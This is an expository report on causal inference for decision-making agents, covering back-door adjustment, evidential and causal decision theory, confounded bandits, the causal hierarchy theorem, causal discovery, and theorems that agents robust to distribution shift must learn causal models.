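Holding a variable fixed blocks a path if the variable is a link in a chain or a common cause of its two neighbours on the path. If two arrows on the path meet head to head at the variable, the path is already blocked, and holding the variable fixed opens it. In the dice game, one die gives no information about the other until someone announces the sum, and then each die determines the other. Adjusting for every recorded variable can therefore make an estimate worse. The rule against adjusting for variables that the action affects exists for a similar reason. Suppose a drug works by reducing fever, and a hospital compares only patients who had the same temperature two days after the decision to treat. Among those patients, the drug will seem to do little.

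The same reasoning appears in more general form in Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting formulas that contain interventions. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, states the second rule for cases with several interventions. With only one, it permits the exchange

P(y | do(x), w) = P(y | x, w)

if w blocks every path between x and y after we delete all the arrows that leave x. Deleting those arrows removes the action's own effects. Any correlation that remains between x and y has some other source. If w accounts for all of it, then among cases with the same w, the correlation in the records is due entirely to the action.

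*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) derives the same rule without a graph. It adds a variable that records whether x arose naturally or someone set it. The rule then follows from the definition of conditional independence, which here requires that learning this variable's value not change the forecast of y once x and w are known.

For the hospital, w is severity. Without the arrow from treatment to recovery, the only connection left between treatment and recovery runs through severity. The recorded recovery rates at each level of severity are therefore the interventional ones, and averaging over the two levels gives the correct 70% and 55%. Pearl's 1994 paper also has a formula that reaches the answer by reweighting the records, dividing the probability of each recorded case by the probability of the action given its causes. The 225 severe patients who recovered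 with treatment then count as 225/0.9 = 250, and the 45 mild ones as 45/0.1 = 450, for a total of 700 in 1,000. The method fails when the probability of the action is zero. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, for example, the records would contain nothing about what happens to severe patients who are left untreated.

Randomised actions satisfy the back-door condition even if no other variables are recorded, because the only arrow into the action comes from the coin. This is why simple prediction worked in the gambling example. Without randomisation, the planner can't tell from the recovery rates whether severity was the only thing that influenced both the doctors' decisions and recovery, so it has to assume this or learn it from another source.

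### When a wrong estimate gives the right choice

A planner may not need correct interventional predictions either. It has to pick the best action, and it can do that even with badly wrong estimates of what each action would do. For example, businesses use models to decide whom to send an offer or an advertisement. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that these decisions can be accurate even when the estimated effects are not.

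Suppose action A is better than action B by a margin m. A planner with biased estimates will still choose A unless the bias favours B by more than m. A bias that raises every action's estimate by the same amount does not change the choice.

In the hospital example, treatment raises recovery by 15 points, but the records were biased against it by 36 points, enough to reverse the planner's choice. If the doctors had treated 60% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones, instead of 90% and 10%, the records would have shown recovery rates of 66% with treatment and 60% without. The estimated benefit of 6 points would have been less than half the true benefit, but the planner would still have correctly chosen to treat everybody. As long as the two treatment percentages add up to 100%, the planner chooses wrongly only if the doctors treat more than two-thirds of the severe cases.

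Bias can even make it easier to identify the better treatment. If the doctors had treated 10% of severe cases and 90% of mild ones, the records would have shown success rates of 86% with the drug and 35% without it. A few dozen patients would probably be enough to reveal a gap that wide, whereas it takes several hundred to establish a true difference of 15 points with any confidence. But the same bias would have made a useless drug look good.

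Fernández-Loría and Provost, in *Causal Classification*, compare two ways of choosing whom to treat. One estimates how much treatment would change each person's outcome. The other predicts only the outcome itself, such as whether the person will buy something, and treats those with a high enough predicted probability. They show that predicting outcomes can be better when outcomes and effects are correlated, when a different cut-off can correct some of the bias, and when there is little data on what people would have done otherwise. Outcome prediction chose well in a real online advertising application. They conclude that, for some purposes, targeting an intervention may be possible without any data on how people behave when they receive it.

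In a hypothetical shop, three groups of customers buy with probabilities of 2%, 6% and 10%, and an advertisement raises each probability by half, or by 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Ranking customers by how likely they are to buy gives the same order as ranking them by the advertisement's effect, and it takes far less data. For the same confidence, an experiment to find which of the top two groups responds more would need about twenty times as many customers as a comparison of their ordinary purchase rates. The difference in effects is half as large as the difference in purchase rates, and estimating it takes four noisy measurements instead of two.

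A shop that advertises to the customers ranked most likely to buy wastes its advertisements if those customers would have bought anyway. Sales figures alone don't show whether likely buyers are also persuadable, so the shop has to learn this from an experiment or from experience with similar customers. Even then, the ranking isn't enough to decide whether advertising is worth its cost, because that depends on how much advertising increases sales.

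### Conditional probability as a theory of choice

So far, the case for prediction has been that it gives the causal answer, or at least the causal choice, under certain conditions. Evidential decision theory makes a stronger claim. It holds that an agent should judge an action by how good the news would be that it had taken it. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) U(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes and U(o) is how much the agent values each. P(o | a) is an ordinary conditional probability. No intervention appears in the formula.

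The theory doesn't recommend forcing up a barometer's needle to prevent a storm. The agent would condition on having pushed the needle up by hand, which is not evidence about the weather. Pearl's 1994 paper describes this solution, which decision analysts use in practice, and grants that it gives the right answer, but objects to the work it requires. Every possible action needs its own variable with its own probabilities. Each combination of actions also needs its own probabilities, because they can't be worked out from those for the separate actions. A planner with a causal graph can calculate all of these from a few mechanisms, even for actions that nobody thought of when drawing the graph. This is a good reason to prefer causal models in complicated settings, but it doesn't show that conditional probabilities give wrong answers.

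In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that whether a strategy is effective is a fact about the world, whatever anyone believes or wants. Her first example is a letter she received from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. The letter said that people with TIAA life insurance live longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers, but that buying a policy would not make her live longer. Buying one for that purpose would therefore be an ineffective strategy. Similarly, canal builders found that spraying oil on swamps stops malaria from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets doesn't.

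Laws of association, which say how often things occur together, don't mark this difference. A long life is more probable given a TIAA policy, yet the policy does nothing. Cartwright's remedy is to compare people who are alike in every other cause of the goal. A strategy S is effective for a goal G if

Σⱼ P(G | S, Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ) > Σⱼ P(G | Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ)

where each Kⱼ is one combination of all the other causes of G. The left side has the same form as the back-door formula. And when S isn't correlated with any other cause of G, the formula reduces to a comparison of plain conditional probabilities, so Cartwright can explain why those often work.

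Cartwright's argument depends on which factors go into the Ks. Her example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected at a higher rate than men overall. In most departments women's chances were about the same as men's or better, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. This counted as a defence against the charge of discrimination because applying to such a department causes rejection. If the gap had instead disappeared when applicants were sorted by how well they could roller-skate, nobody would have accepted that as a defence. Both ways of sorting are equally legitimate as statistics, so we have to know what causes rejection to choose between them. Cartwright concludes that without causal laws there is no general way to tell good strategies from bad ones.

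She considers the objection that roller-skating might make a difference only by accident in a limited sample, and that the true probabilities might be the same for skaters and non-skaters. She replies that misleading correlations can persist over time and across random samples, and can pass any statistical test we would normally accept, so anyone who calls them false needs independent grounds. The head-to-head arrows discussed earlier support her, because holding a common effect fixed creates a correlation between its causes that no increase in sample size will remove.

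### The urge to smoke

A standard test case for the two views is a fictional world in which smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that both inclines them to smoke and gives them cancer. In a population of 1,000, 200 people have the lesion. Of the people with the lesion, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those without it, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Among the 320 smokers, 88 get cancer (27.5%), compared with 52 of the 680 non-smokers (7.6%).

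Someone who enjoys smoking and uses those two figures will abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they are at higher risk. Causal decision theorists think this is a mistake, because whether the person has the lesion is already settled, and the risk is 14% for a randomly chosen person whether or not they smoke. In one version of their theory, the agent calculates an action's expected value under each possible state of the things it can't influence, then averages the results, weighting each by the state's probability without conditioning on the action. Cartwright notes that her formula has the same structure as one that Brian Skyrms proposed. Allan Gibbard and William Harper prefer to use the probability that an outcome would occur if the agent took the action. Cartwright thought this apt but complained that nobody had a method for estimating such probabilities.

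Defenders of evidential decision theory have a reply, often called the tickle defence. The lesion presumably affects people's choices by making them want to smoke. An agent can notice this urge before it decides, and deciding to smoke is then no further evidence of the lesion. Suppose 90% of people with the lesion feel the urge, compared with 10% of those without. Then 260 people feel it, 180 of whom have the lesion, and their risk of cancer is 36% whether or not they smoke, so an evidential agent who feels the urge has no reason to abstain.

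In terms of a causal graph, the tickle defence is that the urge lies between the lesion and the choice, so conditioning on the urge blocks the back-door path. The defence therefore succeeds when the motives the agent can observe satisfy the back-door condition. It fails if the lesion also weakens people's resolve at the last moment in a way they can't notice beforehand, because the choice is then still evidence of the lesion after the agent has taken account of its urge.

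The agent also needs cancer rates for people who felt the urge and resisted, which are hard to find because health surveys seldom ask about resisted urges. Without those rates, it has to judge that smoking adds no information about cancer risk once the urge is known. An evidentialist can fairly call this one more judgement of probability, but the obvious grounds for it are beliefs about how the lesion works.

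The defence looks better suited to machines than to people. A program's choice depends only on its code, its inputs and perhaps some random numbers, and its designers can let it condition on all the inputs. But the defence doesn't work if the program takes its conditional probabilities from people who acted for other reasons, as the model in the prize-or-frog game did. An evidentialist wouldn't accept that game as a counterexample, because an agent that knows it is guessing should not believe that its guess reveals the prize. Still, the agent can know that its choices mean something different from the expert's only if it knows what produced both.

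Newcomb's problem is a harder case for the defence. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The conditional expectation is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they are.

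If the predictor had relied only on motives that the agent can observe in itself, the tickle defence would apply and the evidential agent would take both boxes too. But if the predictor ran an exact copy of the agent's reasoning, the prediction would track the final choice, and the correlation would remain even after the agent accounted for every motive it could notice beforehand. An agent that could list everything the copy took into account would already know what it was going to do. The probability of the outcome given the other choice would then be undefined, just as the hospital's records couldn't describe untreated severe patients if there were none.

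Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, but their disagreement gives little support to planning from observational records. Both sides want the agent to take account of everything it knows about its own situation. They disagree only when, even after the agent has done this, its choice is still evidence about something it can't affect. Neither side thinks that the death rate among other people who made the same choice is generally the right number to use.

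### A casino that exploits its customers' instincts

In the smoking case, the agent uses its own inclination to cancel a misleading correlation. The inclination can also be evidence about what to do. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines that can sense whether a player is drunk. The casino has learned that sober and drunk players respond differently to blinking lights, and it sets the payouts so that each machine pays badly to the people who are drawn to it. The four situations below are equally common, and the players don't know that drunkenness and lights matter.

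| Situation | Player is drawn to | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, no blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors send players to machines at random and find that each machine pays out 30% of the time. Ordinary customers choose by instinct and win 15% of the time on either machine. So P(win | machine) is 15% for both machines, and P(win | do(machine)) is 30% for both. A planner using either probability would be indifferent between the machines, even though the inspectors' experiment was sound.

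A player who knows nothing about the lights or sensors can still win 45% of the time by noticing which machine is tempting and playing the other. Someone drawn to Machine 1 is either sober with no lights or drunk with lights, and Machine 2 pays out 50% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second.

Nor does anyone have to record the players' temptations to discover it. When the inspectors send people to Machine 2, half of those people were drawn to it anyway and win 15% of the time, as ordinary customers do. The overall rate is 30%, so the rate r for the other half has to satisfy

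½ × 15% + ½ × r = 30%

which gives r = 45%. The calculation combines an observational figure with an experimental one, and its result is a counterfactual: how often people who would have played Machine 1 would win if they played Machine 2 instead. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that an agent should choose the action a that maximises

E(Y_a | X = x)

where x is the action it is inclined to take and Y_a is the reward it would get from a. This belongs to the top level of the ladder of causation, because it supposes one action while taking into account that the agent was about to do another.

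They tested the rule in simulations of 1,000 plays, repeated 1,000 times. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which searches for the machine with the best average payout, had a regret of about 150 wins. Guessing would be expected to do equally badly, because its win rate is 15 percentage points below the best policy's. A version that kept separate statistics for each inclination had a regret of 11. Their method also used the customers' past results as a starting estimate of what happens when a player follows instinct, and its regret was about 1. In another version of the casino, Machine 1 had the higher win rate in customers' records (40% against 15%), while Machine 2 had a slightly higher rate in a randomised trial (37.5% against 35%). Going against instinct was again the best policy, with a win rate of 45%, and the three methods had regrets of 84, 13 and 5.

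Despite appearances, the rule that a planner looking ahead needs only interventional predictions still holds here if the agent can notice its inclination before it acts. The inclination is then part of the situation, and the agent needs P(y | do(a), inclination = x), an interventional prediction it can learn by acting at random in each state of mind. One of the paper's reviewers therefore objected, in a report published by NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, that the problem is an ordinary one with an extra observation. The researchers agreed that a standard method can solve the problem this way. They defended their proposal as a way to separate what an agent intends from what it does, and to use observational data, which is easy to collect.

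The reviewer seems to be right about what the agent has to know when it chooses. The simulations don't settle the matter, since the method with separate statistics did nearly as well, and the reviewer pointed out that it had not received the customers' records that gave the other method a head start. Counterfactual reasoning is useful earlier, when nobody has recorded the inclinations and the agent has to work out what they imply from past actions and a randomised trial. The simple calculation above works for two machines. With more, one trial average no longer determines the separate rates for people drawn to each of the other machines, and the proposed solution is to interrupt agents just before they act, note what they intended, and then randomise their choice.

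If an agent's inclination is unrelated to the payouts, splitting its data by inclination slows learning and brings no benefit. This applies to the model in the prize-or-frog game, because it picks its box at random. A drunk gambler's impulse, however, depends on the same facts that set the odds, so the gambler can choose better by considering it, even when the best choice is to do the opposite.

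## Can any amount of observation reveal what interventions do?

The hospital's records gave correct predictions once they included severity, but only on the assumption that nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery. A planner needs such assumptions however much observational data it has, as a case with just two variables shows.

### Three worlds with the same records

Someone watches two lights, X and Y, for years. The lights match in 90% of the records, with both on in 45% and both off in 45%. X alone is on in 5%, and Y alone is on in the other 5%.

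Several mechanisms would produce these records. X may come on at random while Y copies it with a 10% error rate, or the roles may be reversed. Or a hidden coin may control both lights, with X always following the coin and Y following it 90% of the time.

| Mechanism | Y is on when X happens to be on | Y is on when someone switches X on | X is on when someone switches Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 90% | 90% | 50% |
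| Y causes X | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Hidden coin | 90% | 50% | 50% |

However long someone watches, the records are the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden coin controls both. Knowing that X always changes first would rule out Y as the cause, but not the coin. Experiments can distinguish all three quickly. If someone switches X on ten times and Y comes on nine times, that result is about 40 times as likely if X causes Y as if it doesn't. If Y doesn't respond, switching Y on and watching X will show whether Y causes X or the coin controls both.

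### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They describe a world by a structural causal model, in which each observed variable has its own mechanism that calculates its value from other observed variables and unrecorded background factors. The model also gives the probabilities of those factors. A complete model of this kind determines the answer to every question on all three levels of the ladder of causation.

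A higher level "collapses" to a lower one if all models with the same lower-level answers also have the same higher-level answers. The causal hierarchy theorem states that this almost never happens.

"Almost never" here means that if we picked a structural causal model at random, from any distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the possible models, the probability of picking one with a collapse would be zero. A collapse is still possible, just as a random number between 0 and 1 could be exactly ½, which also has probability zero. For example, a collapse occurs if X is random and Y copies it without error, because experiments then determine every counterfactual about the two.

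All the exceptions concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals, and none concern the step a planner needs, from observations to interventions. For every model, there is another that produces the same records but in which interventions have different effects. If one observed variable affects another in the first model, there is a second in which a hidden common cause produces all the correlations, as with the lights. If no observed variable affects another, there is a second model with an effect that never appears in the records.

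Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such an invisible effect, with two hidden coins for each patient. Doctors treat the patient if the coins match. Patients whose first coin is heads recover with or without treatment. Treatment would also cure patients whose first coin is tails and second is heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. In the records, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, as if the treatment did nothing. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

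The theorem means that observational data have to be combined with causal assumptions or, in an adage that Bareinboim and colleagues trace to Cartwright, "no causes in, no causes out". They warn against misreading the theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible. Data alone may still settle a particular question. For example, if every patient in the records took a drug, their recovery rate is also the rate under a policy of giving it to everyone.

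Under the theorem, a system trained on observations may still be right about interventions because it has arrived at the right causal model, but its fit to the data doesn't guarantee this. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much information the interventional answers contain beyond the observational ones. In the worst cases, training a system to predict observations need not make it competent at predicting interventions. The theorem is about passive observation, so an agent that acts has another source of causal knowledge. Whether text counts as observation is a separate question.

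Observation alone can't always test the assumptions a planner needs. Watching the lights, for example, can't confirm that there is no hidden coin, though an experiment could. But *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that even unlimited ideal experiments can't statistically verify any assumption strong enough to yield all counterfactuals from observational and experimental data.

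### A network that can express everything

A large enough neural network can't necessarily learn any causal model from data, even though neural networks can approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using a neural causal model that has a separate network for each variable. Each network takes the variable's direct causes and random noise as inputs, and two networks share a noise source when their variables have a hidden common cause. For any structural causal model, some neural causal model gives the same answers on all three levels of the ladder.

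Training on observations doesn't single out the correct causal model. In the example of the lights, one could build a neural causal model for each of the three mechanisms, and all three models would reproduce the records perfectly. A bigger network wouldn't help, because all three already have the lowest possible training error. Training would still end with one of them, but which one would depend on things like the network's design and starting values.

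Xia and colleagues therefore connect the networks into a model according to an assumed causal graph. They prove that all such models that fit the records give the same interventional prediction exactly when the prediction is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the records together determine it. In that case, the user can take any of these models, replace the network for x with a constant, and run the rest, which is the graph surgery described earlier.

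To find out whether a prediction is identifiable, they train two copies of the model. Both must reproduce the records, but one maximizes the effect of x on y and the other minimizes it. If the two estimates agree, the effect is identifiable. The researchers tested this on simulated data from eight small graphs. The gap between the estimates shrank towards zero in the four graphs with an identifiable effect and stayed large in the other four. They also trained an ordinary model that used P(y | x) in place of P(y | do(x)). It fitted the records better with more data, but it got the effect right in only one of the four identifiable cases, where the two probabilities are equal.

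### Assuming the graph

In this method, the researcher must supply the graph, and makes the substantial claims by leaving arrows out. For the lights, a graph with an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause gives 90% for switching X on. If a hidden common cause is added, there is no single answer. Bareinboim (2025) describes the general procedure as an engine that takes a question, assumptions and data, and determines whether the assumptions and data are enough to answer the question.

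An assumed graph can make up for a missing confounder. Suppose the hospital didn't record severity, but the drug works only by clearing an infection, and severity has no influence on whether the infection clears except through who gets the drug. The records then give the drug's effect on the infection directly. They also give the infection's effect on recovery, as long as we compare patients who had the same treatment, because this blocks the path through severity. Writing m for whether the infection clears, the two effects combine into what is known as the front-door formula:

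P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

If the drug also helps in some other way, or if infections clear less often in severe cases, the formula gives a wrong estimate that looks as precise as a correct one.

### Reading arrows from the data

Causal discovery is the attempt to learn the graph itself. Some methods use tests of which variables are independent and which become independent when another is held fixed. If X and Y are independent but become correlated among cases with the same Z, as two dice do given their sum, then X and Y both cause Z, provided there are no hidden common causes.

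Many other graphs can't be told apart in this way. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which X causes Z and Z causes Y with the reverse chain, in which Y causes Z and Z causes X. In both, X and Y are independent once Z is fixed, and with suitable error rates the two chains produce identical records. If each link copies the previous value with a 10% error rate, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 82% in the first chain and 50% in the reverse one. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and these methods can't distinguish them without further assumptions.

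They also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, not because effects happen to cancel. As Ibeling and Icard note, for any given graph, exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the effects come from a smooth distribution. But people design some systems to make effects cancel. A perfect thermostat turns up the heating whenever it gets colder outside, so the indoor temperature stays constant and is correlated with neither the heating nor the weather. A method that assumes faithfulness would wrongly conclude that neither the heating nor the weather affects the indoor temperature.

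Another family, additive-noise methods, infers the direction of causation by assuming that an effect is some function of its cause plus independent noise. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is that roll plus a coin toss worth 0 or 1. Whatever X is, Y is equally likely to be X or X + 1, so the noise doesn't depend on X. But if we try to write X as a function of Y plus noise, the noise depends on Y. If Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4, but if Y is 7, X must be 6. Only the direction from X to Y fits the assumption.

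Ibeling and Icard point out that observational data determine the whole model when all effects are linear, the noise is non-Gaussian (it doesn't follow a bell curve) and there are no hidden common causes. If the noise is Gaussian instead, both causal directions fit equally well and the asymmetry disappears. The lights don't show the asymmetry either, because their errors are the same in both directions.

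This kind of method can give a definite answer that is wrong. Suppose Y is the cause and takes values from 1 to 7, with 1 and 7 each coming up half as often as each of the other values. X is a dial that turns to Y or Y − 1 with equal probability, except that stops keep it between 1 and 6. The records are exactly the same as with the die and the coin, so an additive-noise method would still identify X as the cause of Y.

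### Changes that nobody planned

Data from several environments can help if the environments differ in only one mechanism. Suppose a second building has the same two lights, but X is on 80% of the time. If X causes Y and nothing else has changed, Y still matches X 90% of the time, whether X is on or off. But when Y is on, X is now on 97% of the time instead of 90%. If Y causes X and only Y's rate has changed, the probabilities of X given Y stay the same and those of Y given X change. The planner can look for the set of probabilities that stayed the same.

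The method relies on the assumption that the change didn't affect a hidden common cause. In the version with the coin, X always follows the coin. If the coin in the second building is biased so that X is on 80% of the time, the records look exactly as they would if X caused Y. The method can also fail if several mechanisms change at once.

In a natural experiment, some outside event changes people's actions for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the hospital runs out of the drug in some months, and 55% of patients recover in those months, compared with 64.5% in months when doctors treat half of the patients. If the shortage affects recovery only through the drug, the hospital can estimate the drug's effect on treated patients without recording severity. In that case, treating half of the patients raised overall recovery by 9.5 percentage points, so the drug raised recovery among the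 treated patients by 19 points.

The 19-point gain applies to the people doctors chose to treat, most of them severe cases. Treating everyone would bring an average gain of only 15 points, which can't be worked out from the shortage. Xia and colleagues' eight graphs include the general one for such cases, and their method correctly found that the effect on the whole population wasn't identifiable. Even the 19-point estimate would be wrong if shortages came during epidemics, when patients were sicker, or if the hospital ran out of other medicines at the same time.

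### A range instead of a number

When the data don't determine an effect, they may still limit it. Ibeling and Icard use an inequality in their proof that holds for any causal model:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

The records show what happened when x occurred. In the remaining cases, forcing x could have led to y every time, never, or anything in between. For the lights, the probability that Y comes on when someone switches X on is therefore between 45% and 95%.

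In the hospital, 27% of all patients were treated and recovered, so if doctors treated everyone, between 27% and 77% would recover. If they treated no one, between 37.5% and 87.5% would. The drug's effect could therefore be anywhere from −60.5 to +39.5 points. With no further assumptions, the range for the effect of one action compared with another is always 100 points wide. It also always includes zero, because a hidden common cause might explain the entire correlation, so these bounds can't justify choosing one action over the other.

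Combining observations with other evidence can narrow the range of possible effects. The shortage shows that exactly 55% of patients recover without the drug, so the drug's effect must be between −28 and +22 points. If the drug also never harms anyone, the effect is between 9.5 and 22 points, and the planner should treat everyone even though it can't tell that the true benefit is 15 points. But the range can be wrong if the assumptions behind it are false. For example, if the drug harms some of the patients whom doctors leave untreated, the true effect could be below 9.5 points.

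### Training networks to find causal graphs

Since 2022, researchers have trained neural networks to do causal discovery. They generate many artificial causal models, draw a dataset from each, and train a network to predict the graph from the dataset. The network can then propose a graph for new data without a fresh search. *Arrow* (2026) predicts which variables are linked and, separately, their causal order, so the graph can't contain a cycle. *Learning Causal Graphs at Scale* (2025) uses data from several domains that share a causal order, and reports faster and more accurate results on new tasks, particularly when samples are small.

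In the terms of *DAG-FM* (2026), a network of this kind approximates P(G | D), the probability of a graph G given the dataset D, under the distribution that generated the training models. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(D | G) P(G). For the lights, P(D | G) can be the same for every mechanism, in which case the mechanisms' relative probabilities depend only on P(G). If, among the training models that produced such records, X caused Y in half, Y caused X in a quarter and a hidden cause drove both in a quarter, a perfectly trained network would give probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, however long anyone watched the lights. *DAG-FM* assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and excluding them would change the probabilities to 67% for X causing Y and 33% for Y causing X.

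So these networks still rely on causal assumptions, which are built into their artificial training data. The assumptions are useful to the extent that real mechanisms resemble the artificial ones. *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark for these systems, warns that a model may score well partly because its training data resemble the test. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) reports that one early system has generalised well only to tasks that share a graph or a causal order with its training data. Newer systems have a broader scope. FoundCause, for example, allows for hidden common causes, and TabCausal's training data include interventions.

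### When nobody has named the variables

All of these methods start with named variables, such as treatment and recovery. A robot with a camera gets only pixels and has to learn which variables to use. Kori and Russo consider a robot pushing a red and a blue block around a table, and describe how far data can determine its representation of the scene. Under suitable assumptions, the learned state matches the true one, except that each learned coordinate may be a weighted sum of the true coordinates plus a constant.

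Suppose the true coordinates are the positions of the two blocks, r and b, and the robot has learned r + b and r − b instead. It has lost no information, and its forecasts can be just as accurate. But raising r + b while holding r − b fixed means moving both blocks, so a planner that assumed it could change each learned coordinate separately would misjudge what the robot can do. Stronger assumptions guarantee that the learned coordinates match the true ones apart from their order, scale and zero point. Those differences are harmless if the robot's actions and goals are expressed in the same coordinates.

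Even with the right variables, observation determines the causal graph only up to Markov equivalence, and Kori and Russo caution that equivalent graphs can imply different effects for the same action. They discuss a 2026 analysis of LeJEPA, a method for learning representations by prediction. LeJEPA has formal guarantees about what it recovers, but they don't specify which variables are causes or what an action would change. Describing the scene more coarsely, as blocks instead of pixels, doesn't remove the difficulty, since *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the causal hierarchy theorem for such simplified models.

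## Must an agent that copes with changed environments have learned a causal model?

Records of the two lights don't show what switching X on would do. But if an agent keeps making good choices about the lights after people have interfered with them in many ways, it seems that the agent must have acquired this missing causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt prove that, for a wide class of decisions, an agent that chooses well under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it, whatever the agent's design and training.

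The related good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, proves only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial, as Richens and Everitt point out. People often cite the theorem as proof of a stronger claim, that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it.

A guessing game shows how the missing knowledge affects a choice. The agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether light Y is on, without seeing either light. It knows from the records that each light is on half the time and that they match 90% of the time. It is then told that someone will switch X on with probability 70%, and otherwise will switch Y off. If X causes Y, Y will be on 63% of the time (0.7 × 90%), so the agent should guess "on". If Y causes X, or a hidden coin controls both, Y will be on only 35% of the time (0.7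 × 50%), so it should guess "off". An agent that has only the records will have a regret of at least about 14 percentage points in one of these cases, even if it hedges by randomizing its guess.

### Which changes count

In Richens and Everitt's setting, the environment is a causal graph that includes every common cause, though the agent may see only some of the variables. The agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and some of the variables.

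A local intervention changes a variable's value from v to f(v), where f is a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. The rule may set the variable to a constant, add a fixed amount to it, or swap on and off. Hiding some of the agent's inputs also counts as a local intervention. A mixture of local interventions picks one of them at random with given probabilities, like the 70% and 30% in the guessing game. Because the rules ignore other variables, the changes make sense in any causal graph. If Y causes X, for example, a rule that made Y depend on X would create a loop.

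The theorems need two assumptions. The first is that the decision doesn't affect any variable that affects the payoff, which is true of guessing, diagnosing and classifying, but not of driving. The second is that the best policy depends on the environment, so no single action is best in every state.

The hospital example at the start of this report doesn't satisfy the assumption about the best policy. Treatment helps both severe and mild patients, so treating everyone is best whatever the share of severe cases. A machine that always treats will cope with any change in that share, even if it has no representation of severity.

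### What the theorems state

By Theorem 1, if an agent chooses the best policy under every mixture of local interventions, then in almost all environments its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect the payoff, directly or indirectly. "Almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. An exception would be an environment where the expected payoff depends only on the average of a price, and some variable changes how much the price fluctuates but not its average.

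Theorem 2 allows some regret. If the agent's regret is at most δ under each of these changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities are at most proportional to δ. Every arrow in the recovered graph is also in the true causal graph, but the recovered graph may omit arrows that represent weak effects.

Theorem 3 goes in the other direction. Anyone who has the causal model can calculate the best policy under any such change, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. This holds for any payoff that depends on the modelled variables. An agent's choices in pursuit of one goal, across enough changed environments, therefore contain the information needed to pursue other goals there. (*General agents contain world models* (2025), by contrast, is about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanged environment.)

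None of this guarantees that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments rewards learning a causal model, but that an agent can't learn one if its training data don't determine it. They apply this to classifiers. Suppose a system learns to predict a disease from symptoms and is then used in a population where the frequency of the disease or the symptoms has changed. To adapt to all such changes, it must have learned whether the disease causes the symptoms or the symptoms cause the disease, and the original records may not be enough to determine which.

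### Reading a probability from a change of guess

The proof treats the agent as a black box. An experimenter describes a change, sees which decision the agent makes, and repeats this with other changes.

Suppose again that the agent earns a point for guessing Y correctly. The experimenter sets X to 1 with probability p and otherwise sets Y to 0. When p is low, Y is usually 0, so the agent guesses 0. As p rises, the agent's best guess may change to 1, and it does so at the point p* where both values of Y are equally likely:

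p* × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = ½

If setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.9, the guess flips at p* = 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. To recover the unknown 0.9, the experimenter can find the flip point by trying different values of p, then divide 0.5 by it. By halving the remaining range with each question, the experimenter can locate the flip to within about a thousandth in ten questions. If the agent guesses 0 even when p is 1, the experimenter can pair "set X to 1" with "set Y to 1" instead.

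Richens and Everitt's own worked example has two hidden variables with two values each, and allows any payoffs that satisfy the assumptions. It gives the flip point as

p* = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₀)

Here Δ₁ is the advantage in expected payoff of one decision over the other under the intervention of interest, and Δ₀ is the same advantage under the intervention paired with it. In the guessing game, guessing 1 is ahead by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when X is set to 1, and behind by 1 when Y is set to 0. The formula gives 1/(1 + 0.8), which is again about 0.56. (The sentence after the formula in the paper swaps which decision is best on each side of the flip, but the value is right.)

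The experimenter then does the same with "set X to 0". If the probability that Y equals 1 is 10% instead of 90%, X must affect Y.

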